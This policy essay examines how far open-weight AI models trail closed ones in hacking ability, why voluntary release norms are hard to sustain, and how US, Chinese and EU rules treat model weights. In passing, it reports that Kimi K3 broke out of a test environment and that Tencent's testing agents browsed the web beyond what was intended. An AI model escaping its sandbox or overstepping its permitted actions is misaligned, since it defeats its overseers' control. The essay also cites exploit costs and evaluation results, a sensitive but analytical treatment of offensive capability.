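An open model can match a closed one on benchmarks and still be less useful. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Long tasks can also expose weaknesses that short ones miss. On The Last Ones, a multi-step hacking task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although the two models had scored about the same on short tasks. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

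Epoch also leaves out closed models without enough public test results, and leading developers sometimes keep their best models private. If one of these models had a capability first, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

But test scores may also make open models look further behind than they are. AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Users can improve a model after its release by fine-tuning it or by writing better software around it.

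Safeguards matter more if the worry is misuse. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. So an open model that is months behind the closed ones might still be the most capable model that will help a criminal.

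Price can also matter. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

A model also doesn't have to match the frontier to do harm. In an October study by Epoch, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to develop attacks on the flaws they repaired. It produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The same month, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to The Business Times. For some kinds of misuse, then, the important date may be when an open model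 becomes good enough for the task, which can be well before it matches the best closed model.

### Did an open model match Claude Mythos Preview on time?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Adding four to seven months to April 2026 gives a forecast that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

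AISI did not make this forecast, and it said its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind leading systems. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported his statement, along with a warning that open models could soon reach similar hacking ability.

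Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. Moonshot published the weights after the test under a custom license, as TechInformed notes. If a single success counts as a match, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview within about four months, at or slightly before the start of the forecast period.

Kimi K3 did not match Mythos Preview if a match means doing as well on average. Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten and averaged 17. The difference in completed attacks could easily be luck. If both models were equally likely to succeed and four of the twenty attempts succeeded, Kimi K3 would have had at most one success about 29% of the time. The difference in average steps is stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was weaker. By July, the best American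 models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, these models gained the ability to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

An attacker may not need reliability, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance of success each give a 65% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts have no consequences on the simulated network, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the first failure might alert somebody.

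AISI doesn't appear to have published results on this range for the later open models GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open or Mistral Large 4, so they shouldn't be counted as having failed. Of the three, GLM-5.3 is the most likely to have matched Mythos Preview, because Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, well above the 32% that the two institutes measured for Kimi K3. However, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks. If Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

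The forecast was therefore roughly right, or slightly late, about when an open model would first succeed. It is unknown whether any open model had matched Mythos Preview's average performance by the end of November.

The same method gives a forecast for a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, solved the range in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

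AISI published the result on 1 December, but OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. The lag begins when a closed model has the capability, and testing can come months later. If the September version already had the ability, adding four to seven months gives January to April 2027. Counting from AISI's announcement would give April to July. Anyone who makes this forecast should decide in advance whether one successful run by an open model is enough, since the verdict on Kimi K3 depends on that.

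### Forecasts under different conditions

In October 2026 DeepSeek and Z.ai had equally good open models on the Artificial Analysis index, so little would have changed if only one of them had held back. But if Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 14 points higher, the delay before that level of ability became public would depend on Moonshot alone.

All three companies are Chinese, and in October China's commerce ministry proposed export limits that could cover their strongest models. If the limits stopped these companies from publishing, the date a capability becomes public would depend on firms elsewhere, such as Meta and Mistral. Profits from complements would then matter more, because Meta can use them to pay for training, while Mistral has none.

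The table gives a forecast for each of four conditions. "Near the frontier" means close enough to catch up within the four to seven months seen in 2026.

| Condition | Forecast | What would move the lag | Observation that would show the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several willing firms near the frontier | About four to seven months. Restraint by one firm adds little. | Cheaper training, better algorithms and distillation, which shorten catch-up time | Two or more firms publish models of similar strength within weeks of each other, and the lag stays about the same when one of them skips a release. |
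| One willing firm near the frontier | That firm's catch-up time plus its holding-back time. If it stops publishing, the lag jumps to the next firm's total. | The firm's finances, its computing capacity, and how much it could earn by keeping its lead to itself | The same firm has the best open model by a wide margin over several releases, and the lag grows whenever it delays one. |
| No willing firm near the frontier | Longer than seven months, and possibly more than a year, as with GPT-4 | The cost of training for firms further behind, and whether leading firms publish their older models | The lag on private tests grows over several release cycles while every leading firm keeps its best model closed. |
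| Legal limits in one large country | The smallest total among firms outside the limits. The lag doesn't change if one of those firms would have published first anyway. | How far firms abroad are behind those inside the country, and how much they relied on those firms' weights | Firms inside the country withhold weights or remove the restricted abilities while firms abroad keep publishing. If the limits cover only hacking, the lag for hacking grows more than the general lag. |

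## Can a voluntary norm against release hold?

A release norm is a voluntary, shared expectation among companies about which model weights they should not publish, or what they must do before publishing them. Since one firm can make a capability public, the norm has to restrain every firm able to build the model. The firms need a line clear enough that they can agree on which models cross it, a way to detect violations, and a penalty large enough to deter them.

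Breaches of the norm are easy to detect because a company can't publish weights in secret, although testers may need weeks to work out whether the model is strong enough for the norm to cover it. Enforcing the norm with penalties is harder. If a member of a price cartel undercuts the others, they can punish it until it raises its price again, which stops the damage to them. A company punished for publishing weights may agree not to do it again, but everyone who downloaded them still has them. The threat of a penalty therefore has to deter the first release.

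### When it pays to comply

Economists study this kind of cooperation as a repeated game, in which players face the same choice every year and can react to what the others did before. Suppose that companies withhold their strongest weights as long as nobody publishes, and that the norm ends for good after the first release. A company that publishes makes a one-time gain, G. From the next year on it loses B, the amount by which the norm made it better off each year. The company values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, a dollar the year after at δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. It complies if its gain is no larger than everything it would lose:

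G ≤ Bδ + Bδ² + Bδ³ + … = Bδ/(1 − δ)

In the earlier worked example, the firm with 40% of a complement market gained $1.2bn by publishing a finished model. If δ is 0.9, the right side is nine times B. The firm publishes if B is $0.1bn a year, because breaking the norm then costs it $0.9bn, and complies if B is $0.2bn, because the cost rises to $1.8bn. It breaks even when B is about $0.13bn.

That looks like a modest requirement, but it depends on favorable assumptions.

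| Assumption | Smallest yearly benefit (B) that stops the firm from publishing |
|---|---|
| The norm ends for good after a release, and δ is 0.9 | $0.13bn |
| The same, but δ is 0.8 | $0.30bn |
| δ is 0.9, but each of five other firms has a 5% chance per year of breaking the norm first | $0.52bn |
| δ is 0.9, but the others go back to withholding after two years | $0.70bn |

The lower δ might describe a startup that isn't sure it will still have money next year. With five unreliable partners who decide independently, the norm has only a 77% chance of surviving each year, so the firm has less future benefit to protect. The last row matters because the other firms would have good reason to forgive a release. It makes one generation of models public, and withholding the next could still do some good. But if the firm expects forgiveness, it risks only two years of benefits by publishing.

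These figures all assume that the norm benefits the firm. A company that sells access to a closed model benefits because it can charge more when there are no strong free models. A chip maker may sell less if models stay expensive, so its B can be negative. If the norm costs it $0.1bn a year and δ is 0.9, the right side of the condition is −$0.9bn. The chip maker would then publish a model even if the release itself lost $0.8bn, as long as it ended the norm. A more patient chip maker has more reason to break the norm, because it gives more weight to the years of cheap models that would follow.

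The usual punishment, in which rivals publish their own models, also fails against a firm that profits from complementary products. It makes models even cheaper, which is what the firm wanted. A norm against release therefore appeals most to companies like Anthropic, which keep their weights private even without one.

### What could make the norm worth more to a firm

Fear of a disaster could raise B even for a chip maker. Suppose a catastrophic attack using an open model would cost the firm $20bn through lawsuits, lost sales and stricter laws. If the norm lowers the annual chance of such an attack by one percentage point, it is worth an extra $0.2bn a year to the firm. The norm adds no such value if the firm believes somebody outside it will publish a similar model anyway. Firms will also disagree about the danger, and the least worried will be the most tempted to publish, as in the unilateralist's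 curse.

Customers and investors could push a developer to follow the norm or to break it. A bank or a power company may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. But many customers want weights because the supplier can't take them back, and more than 250 organizations signed the July 2026 letter against premature restrictions. Investors who fear lawsuits might press a firm to comply, while shareholders in a chip maker also profit from cheap models. Release can also earn political credit. Mark Zuckerberg presents Meta's open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). On that view, a strong Chinese release gives Meta a reason to publish more.

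Expected regulation can also strengthen or weaken a voluntary norm. Firms may hold back releases to persuade a government that it doesn't need to legislate, although each would prefer to leave the restraint to the others. But a firm that expects a ban next year has little reason to protect the norm this year, because the ban will soon replace it and this may be the firm's last chance to publish.

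Companies could also penalize a firm that breaks the norm, for instance by refusing to sell it computing power. But competitors that agree to withhold products or boycott another company may violate antitrust law unless lawmakers adopt a proposed exemption.

### What developers have promised

Three public commitments are most relevant to Meta, Nvidia and the other large developers. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta has its own rules, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Moonshot has also announced a limit on what it will publish.

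| Commitment | Does it cover publishing weights? | Who judges? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Only if publishing counts as deployment | Each company, using thresholds it sets itself | No stated penalty |
| Meta's framework | Yes | Two Meta executives | Internal review; any fine would have to come from law |
| White House accord | Not in its four layers of controls | Each company, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
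| Moonshot's limit | Yes, for hacking ability | Moonshot | No stated penalty |

The Seoul signatories promised to define the severe risks they would consider intolerable. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Publishing weights is probably a form of deployment, but the text doesn't settle this. It mentions weights only in passages about security, where the companies promise to protect those that are "unreleased," so a company could keep that promise and later publish the weights itself.

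The commitments require signatories to explain their thresholds publicly and report how they apply them. But companies may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm, and no outside body has the power to declare a breach. The original signatories included Meta, Google, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). They did not include Nvidia, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot, though more organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

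There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

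*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares what developers did after Seoul and finds no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework for severe risks, but the paper finds only a policy for moderating what users type, with no further testing of capabilities. Meta had published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own framework, which didn't require one. The paper appeared on a preprint server in February 2026 but is dated July 2025, so it describes practices from before Meta's latest framework.

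Özcan and colleagues also contrast Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic had warned that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They conclude that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous to release openly. The example is suggestive, but general benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons. Anthropic also sells access to its models, so it had a commercial reason to keep Opus 4's weights private anyway.

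Özcan and colleagues' best evidence of an emerging norm comes from OpenAI. The company promised to test its planned open-weight model, later released as gpt-oss, against the framework it uses for closed models, and then delayed the release, citing safety. Özcan and colleagues think this could set a precedent for testing open models before release, but point out that OpenAI was applying its own standard without outside oversight.

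Meta's rules have since become more explicit. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists "open release" as a kind of deployment. Meta promises to report on the risks of every frontier model it releases, open or closed, and to update the report if it later opens a closed model. It tests models before adding safeguards, which is a sensible way to assess weights that other people can modify.

Meta has also changed the threshold. Under the 2025 version, Meta would stop developing a model whose risks it couldn't mitigate only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post about that version. One company's release could then give another a reason to release a model with the same ability, since the later model wouldn't be unique. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, which a model can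 do even if similar ones exist.

But Meta still judges its own releases, which its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can approve. Meta's board oversees the process and employees can report violations, but they all work for or oversee the company that would collect G. An outside critic could use Meta's reports to argue that a release was reckless, but only after the weights were public.

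Nvidia matters more to the complement argument because a dominant chip maker should have the strongest incentive to release models openly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that nine developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon but not Nvidia, had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger precautions. METR notes that Nvidia's policy emphasizes risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes.

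Nvidia and Meta both signed the White House accord, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor assesses these controls, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. None of the layers limits which weights a company may publish, and Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open sixteen days after the signing.

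The auditor is an improvement on Seoul, but the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It could still lead to a release norm, because the companies promised to meet and develop shared standards and acknowledged that governments might eventually make the steps law. No Chinese or European developer signed, so even a strict standard would not have covered DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

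Moonshot has set the most specific limit. In October it said it aimed not to publish any weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, as the phrase suggests, Moonshot could publish a model that hacks as well as the best one at OpenAI or Anthropic. The limit would also rise whenever one of those companies improved its models, even if the company offered them only to selected customers. It would prevent an open model from being the first with a new hacking ability, but the ability could still become public later.

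A norm about what to do before a release costs a firm much less than a norm against releasing. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If δ is 0.9 per year, waiting a month to collect $1.2bn costs a firm only about $10m, as long as no rival publishes first. Defenders would get a month to fix vulnerabilities, and the firm would keep nearly all of its gain. A firm with a negative B might accept this, since it wouldn't have to give up cheap models.

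### Why did Chinese developers weaken their models' hacking skills?

In late 2026, several Chinese companies took precautions that went beyond a written promise. Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November after limiting its cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as finding and fixing flaws, and leaving out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent also said its own specialists had tested the model and found that it gave no meaningful help with harmful biological experiments. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent planned to publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests.

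Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material and from the environments where the model practiced tasks, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results. If they are accurate, the measures doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it.

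The Business Times reports that in August, before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This gave those organizations a chance to fix the flaws before the release, but it did not make the model weaker.

These measures restrain only the original developer. Someone who downloads a filtered model can train it further on hacking material, and a model that already writes good code is a useful place to start. This costs far less than building a new model, so many more people can undo the filtering than can break a norm among developers. It isn't clear how much of the lost hacking ability they could restore.

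Ordinary commercial interest could explain much of what the companies did, though they may also be following an emerging norm. Few legitimate customers need a model to write malware, so leaving that material out loses few sales. Moonshot and Tencent also had reputations to repair after embarrassing incidents. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and in October Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. For these precautions G was probably small, so even a small B would have been enough. The companies' restraint is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if it cost them $1.2bn.

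The developers may also have acted because they expected state rules. China's commerce ministry proposed its export limits about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and Tencent released Hy4 the following month. However, Moonshot says it filtered the training data, which it must have done before the model was finished, so it probably made the decision before the ministry published its draft. It may have known that limits were coming, because the ministry had reportedly begun discussing them with other developers by July. Z.ai's review in August also came before the draft.

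Tencent's choices don't closely match the reported draft rules. The ministry proposed restricting tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities, but Tencent kept the training that helps Hy4 find them. Tencent also tested for biological risks, which don't appear in press descriptions of the draft. If it had only wanted to comply with the coming rules, it might have limited Hy4's ability to find vulnerabilities further and skipped the biological testing. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship's weights fits the draft better, because the draft could restrict the overseas use of any "world-leading" language model.

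Mistral, which is based outside China, published Large 4 in the same month that Tencent released Hy4, but it is not known to have removed hacking skills as Tencent did. This suggests that Chinese rules matter, though Mistral may have judged the risk differently. Chinese rules may also not be the full explanation. DeepSeek faces the same government as Tencent and Moonshot, but The Business Times doesn't list it among the companies that have reduced their models' offensive abilities.

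Later behavior could separate these explanations better. If the companies restore the missing skills after the ministry drops its proposal, or sell a version with full hacking ability inside China and export only the weakened one, they were probably responding to the state. If they restore the skills when customers offer to pay for them, commercial interest is the better explanation. A norm would be more likely if developers in several countries adopted the same limit, criticized those that exceeded it, and kept to it after a competitor gained customers by ignoring it.

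The most convincing evidence that a voluntary norm can hold would be a company that finished a model above its own stated limit, could legally and profitably release the weights, and still kept them private. Moonshot's limit probably wouldn't have required it to withhold Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI had found to be much worse at hacking than the best closed models.

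## Can governments stop a firm that wants to release?

A government can usually stop a company within its reach from publishing weights if it acts before publication. Unlike a voluntary norm, a law doesn't need the company's consent, and its penalties can exceed anything the company would earn from the release. After publication, a government can make it harder to find the weights, rent computing to run them or use them in a business, but it can't retrieve the copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but "only at the right chokepoints."

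Governments could target the developer, the sites that host weights, the cloud companies that serve models, the businesses that use them, or the chips that developers need for training.

### The developer before publication

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can act against a single developer. Anthropic had released two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday evening the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

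The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a license. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former State Department and White House official Chris McGuire explains that US export law can also cover foreigners inside the United States, because giving them controlled technology counts as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

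The government soon relaxed the order. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners," and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. An executive order issued ten days before the first letter had disclaimed any licensing requirement for models, so Anthropic had little reason to expect one.

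Graylin and Rosenwasser call the June letter the first U.S. export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. McGuire points out that the Biden administration had already regulated exports of models, although the Trump administration didn't enforce those controls. But the letter seems to be the first such control to take a model offline.

The letter worked because Anthropic ran every copy of the model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on launch day, people would have had three days to download them, and the letter could have stopped only Anthropic's own service. A government can let a closed model launch and intervene if a problem appears, but it has to decide about an open model before release, when it knows least about what users will find.

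American law also makes it harder to stop publication than to restrict a service. The Biden administration's 2025 rule exempted weights that a developer had made public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this exemption gave countries facing the controls a reason to turn to open models. A ban on publishing weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections regardless.

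Congress has left most regulation of model releases to the executive and the states. Graylin and Rosenwasser's July survey of American rules lists a voluntary 30-day review before release, a California safety law in force since January and a New York law due to take effect in 2027. It lists no federal statute that requires a license to publish weights or makes developers liable for harm their models cause.

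### Hosts, clouds and business users

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Once a model's weights are published, a ban has to work through intermediaries, each of which controls only some of the ways to get or use the model.

Hosting sites are the most obvious place to start because most people download weights from a few of them. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model. The order would also have to cover derived models, which would remain after the original was deleted. But Alibaba runs its own hosting site in China, ModelScope, and people can also pass copies directly to each other. A takedown in the first hours might prevent many copies, but after a few weeks it would mainly inconvenience casual users.

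Cloud companies matter more for the largest models, since few people own machines that can run a trillion parameters. By July 2026, people in Washington were discussing sanctions and whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to an essay in Lawfare. The Decoder reported that the administration favored selective bans over blanket restrictions. A selective ban could still affect a lot of business, since Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. If American clouds had to stop serving some of those models, customers without their own hardware would have to switch models or find a foreign host.

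A ban on serving Chinese models could also encourage American firms to publish their own. In the release condition, a firm's gain depends on how much better its model is than the best one already open. If American companies cannot legally use Kimi K3, the best open model available to them is worse, so Meta or Nvidia can gain more by releasing a replacement. The ban would then reduce dependence on Chinese developers but increase the number of strong models that anyone can download.

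Business users already face legal risks. National Law Review warns that a company subject to US export controls can risk violating them through how it uses a Chinese model such as DeepSeek or Qwen. It recommends weighing a model's legal restrictions alongside its abilities. These risks deter a bank or a defense supplier, which employs lawyers and has licenses to lose, but a rule about which model to use won't deter a criminal group that already breaks hacking laws.

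So restrictions on users work much better for a government worried about reliance on foreign technology than for one worried about misuse. Sanctions on a developer have a similar limit. They could cut its income and make its next model harder to finance, but they would not affect copies of the model it last released.

### Chips for training the next model

Controls on chips affect what a developer can train in the future, and therefore how long it takes to catch up. They can also limit how many copies of an existing model people can run. A ban on publication instead affects how long a developer holds back a model it has already trained.

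The evidence on chip controls is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have reduced the computing available to Chinese companies, but points out that they didn't stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open models. Developers can get more from each chip by improving their algorithms and how they run their models. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that the controls may have backfired by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper systems and then give them away.

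The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster without them. According to ChinaTalk (2026), which relies on Epoch AI's estimates, the largest training runs for Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and China was still short of computing power in October. Just Security argues that controls may delay a rival and complicate its path to the frontier, but can no longer determine who leads in AI. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix vulnerabilities.

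China has also limited its own supply of AI chips. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than domestic chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser interpret this as an attempt to create demand for Chinese chips. If they are right, the Chinese government was willing to accept slower progress on models to help its chip industry.

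### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a license. Of these, 23 concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six whose export the draft would ban and 17 that would need a license. The banned group includes AI tools that generate and alter malicious code, while tools that help find vulnerabilities would need a license.

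A general-purpose model can need a license even if nobody designed it for hacking. According to ChinaTalk, the draft covers a large model's weights and other core technology if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Training it took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten for overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure.

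As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold. Four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The most capable models from DeepSeek and Z.ai were too small to reach it, although ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass it. A developer could stay below the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the ranking test might still cover that model. The draft names no ranking body, and a fairly weak model could reach the top ten if enough people used it.

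The draft adds a test based on training data. China's data laws single out "important data", whose leak or misuse could endanger national security or the economy, and the more sensitive "core data". Exporting a model trained on core data would be illegal. Exporting one trained on important data would require a license whatever the model's size, with two exceptions. One covers data that anyone can legally obtain. The other applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and didn't substantially improve research ability in a sensitive field, the developer took safety measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data.

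Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that these exceptions remove only the data test. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters would need a license even if its developer had used no important data. A much smaller model would also need one if important data made up 5% of its training material.

The draft's treatment of a model in the licensed group would also depend on how the model leaves China. The table shows the rules for each route, based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, which the news site IT之家 reprinted (2026).

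| How foreigners get to use the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an interface for other software | Outside the export rules |
| In a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the export rules |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license |
| By downloading openly published weights | Automatic license |
| By receiving the weights for their own servers under a private contract | Ordinary license |
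| By using technology that is already public | Outside the export rules |

A company that wants to publish weights would therefore have to apply, but could expect approval almost immediately. This makes the draft less of an obstacle to open models than its thresholds suggest. The government would still learn of each release in advance, and could later stop approving applications automatically. Thorbecke reaches the same conclusion in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so now. Automatic approval presumably wouldn't cover the six prohibited technologies, since licenses are for restricted ones.

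If the final rules keep this provision, they will be a poor explanation for a decision like Alibaba's to withhold its flagship in November. Alibaba may have been unsure whether the provision would remain, or may have expected officials to discourage a release informally.

One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. It also notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The broadcaster has an interest in making the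 rules look light, but outsiders can easily check whether the weights were published. Registration seems to have delayed these two companies by a few days at most.

The consultation closed on 15 November, a deadline that National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also gives. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis, published two days later but based on documents from October, treats the new entries as proposals. Registration continues until the final list takes effect. The draft may speed up some releases. It does not cover technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final.

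### European duties for open models

The European Union's AI Act regulates open models without requiring a license to publish them. Developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must normally also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but Article 53 exempts open-source models from these two duties. Article 54 exempts foreign developers of open-source models from appointing a representative in the EU.

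The Act's reason for the exemption is that open models are already fairly transparent, because anyone can inspect the weights and the information published with them. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. A license with commercial restrictions may not qualify.

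The exemption disappears if the model poses a systemic risk, meaning it is powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. Being able to inspect such a model doesn't make it safe, so Article 55 requires its developer to test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the Act's preamble, regulators especially need early notice of open releases, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release.

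The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. China's threshold is ten times higher, so the largest Chinese models exceed only the European one. Neither threshold is a reliable measure of ability. By Epoch's estimates, the presumption would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, a much better model that took far less computing to train. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices that the model is dangerous.

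The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. This could mean switching off the service for a closed model, but the developer of an open one could do little more than delete its own download page and ask other sites to do the same.

The preamble denies the open-source exemptions to components that the supplier makes money from, for example through paid support or services on a software platform. A developer that ties its free model to its own paid service could lose the exemption. Publishing weights on an open site doesn't by itself count as making money. It is much less clear whether a chip maker would lose the exemption if it published a model that anyone can run anywhere and profited only from increased chip sales. Even if it did, the extra duties would be paperwork, which wouldn't deter a firm that expects to gain hundreds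 of millions of dollars.

Product liability could cost such firms more. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that a revised EU directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats AI systems as products and holds developers strictly liable for defects, so a victim need not prove carelessness. The directive excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and courts may have to decide whether that exclusion covers a model that a firm gives away to sell something else. A victim would still have to show that a defect in the model caused the harm, which is difficult if a criminal had altered the model first.

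### A state's own reasons to favor release

Governments have overridden commercial interests in AI several times. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. A Chinese security review forced the companies to reverse the deal. According to ChinaTalk, Announcement 48 would let China stop similar deals through export law by requiring a license before control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner.

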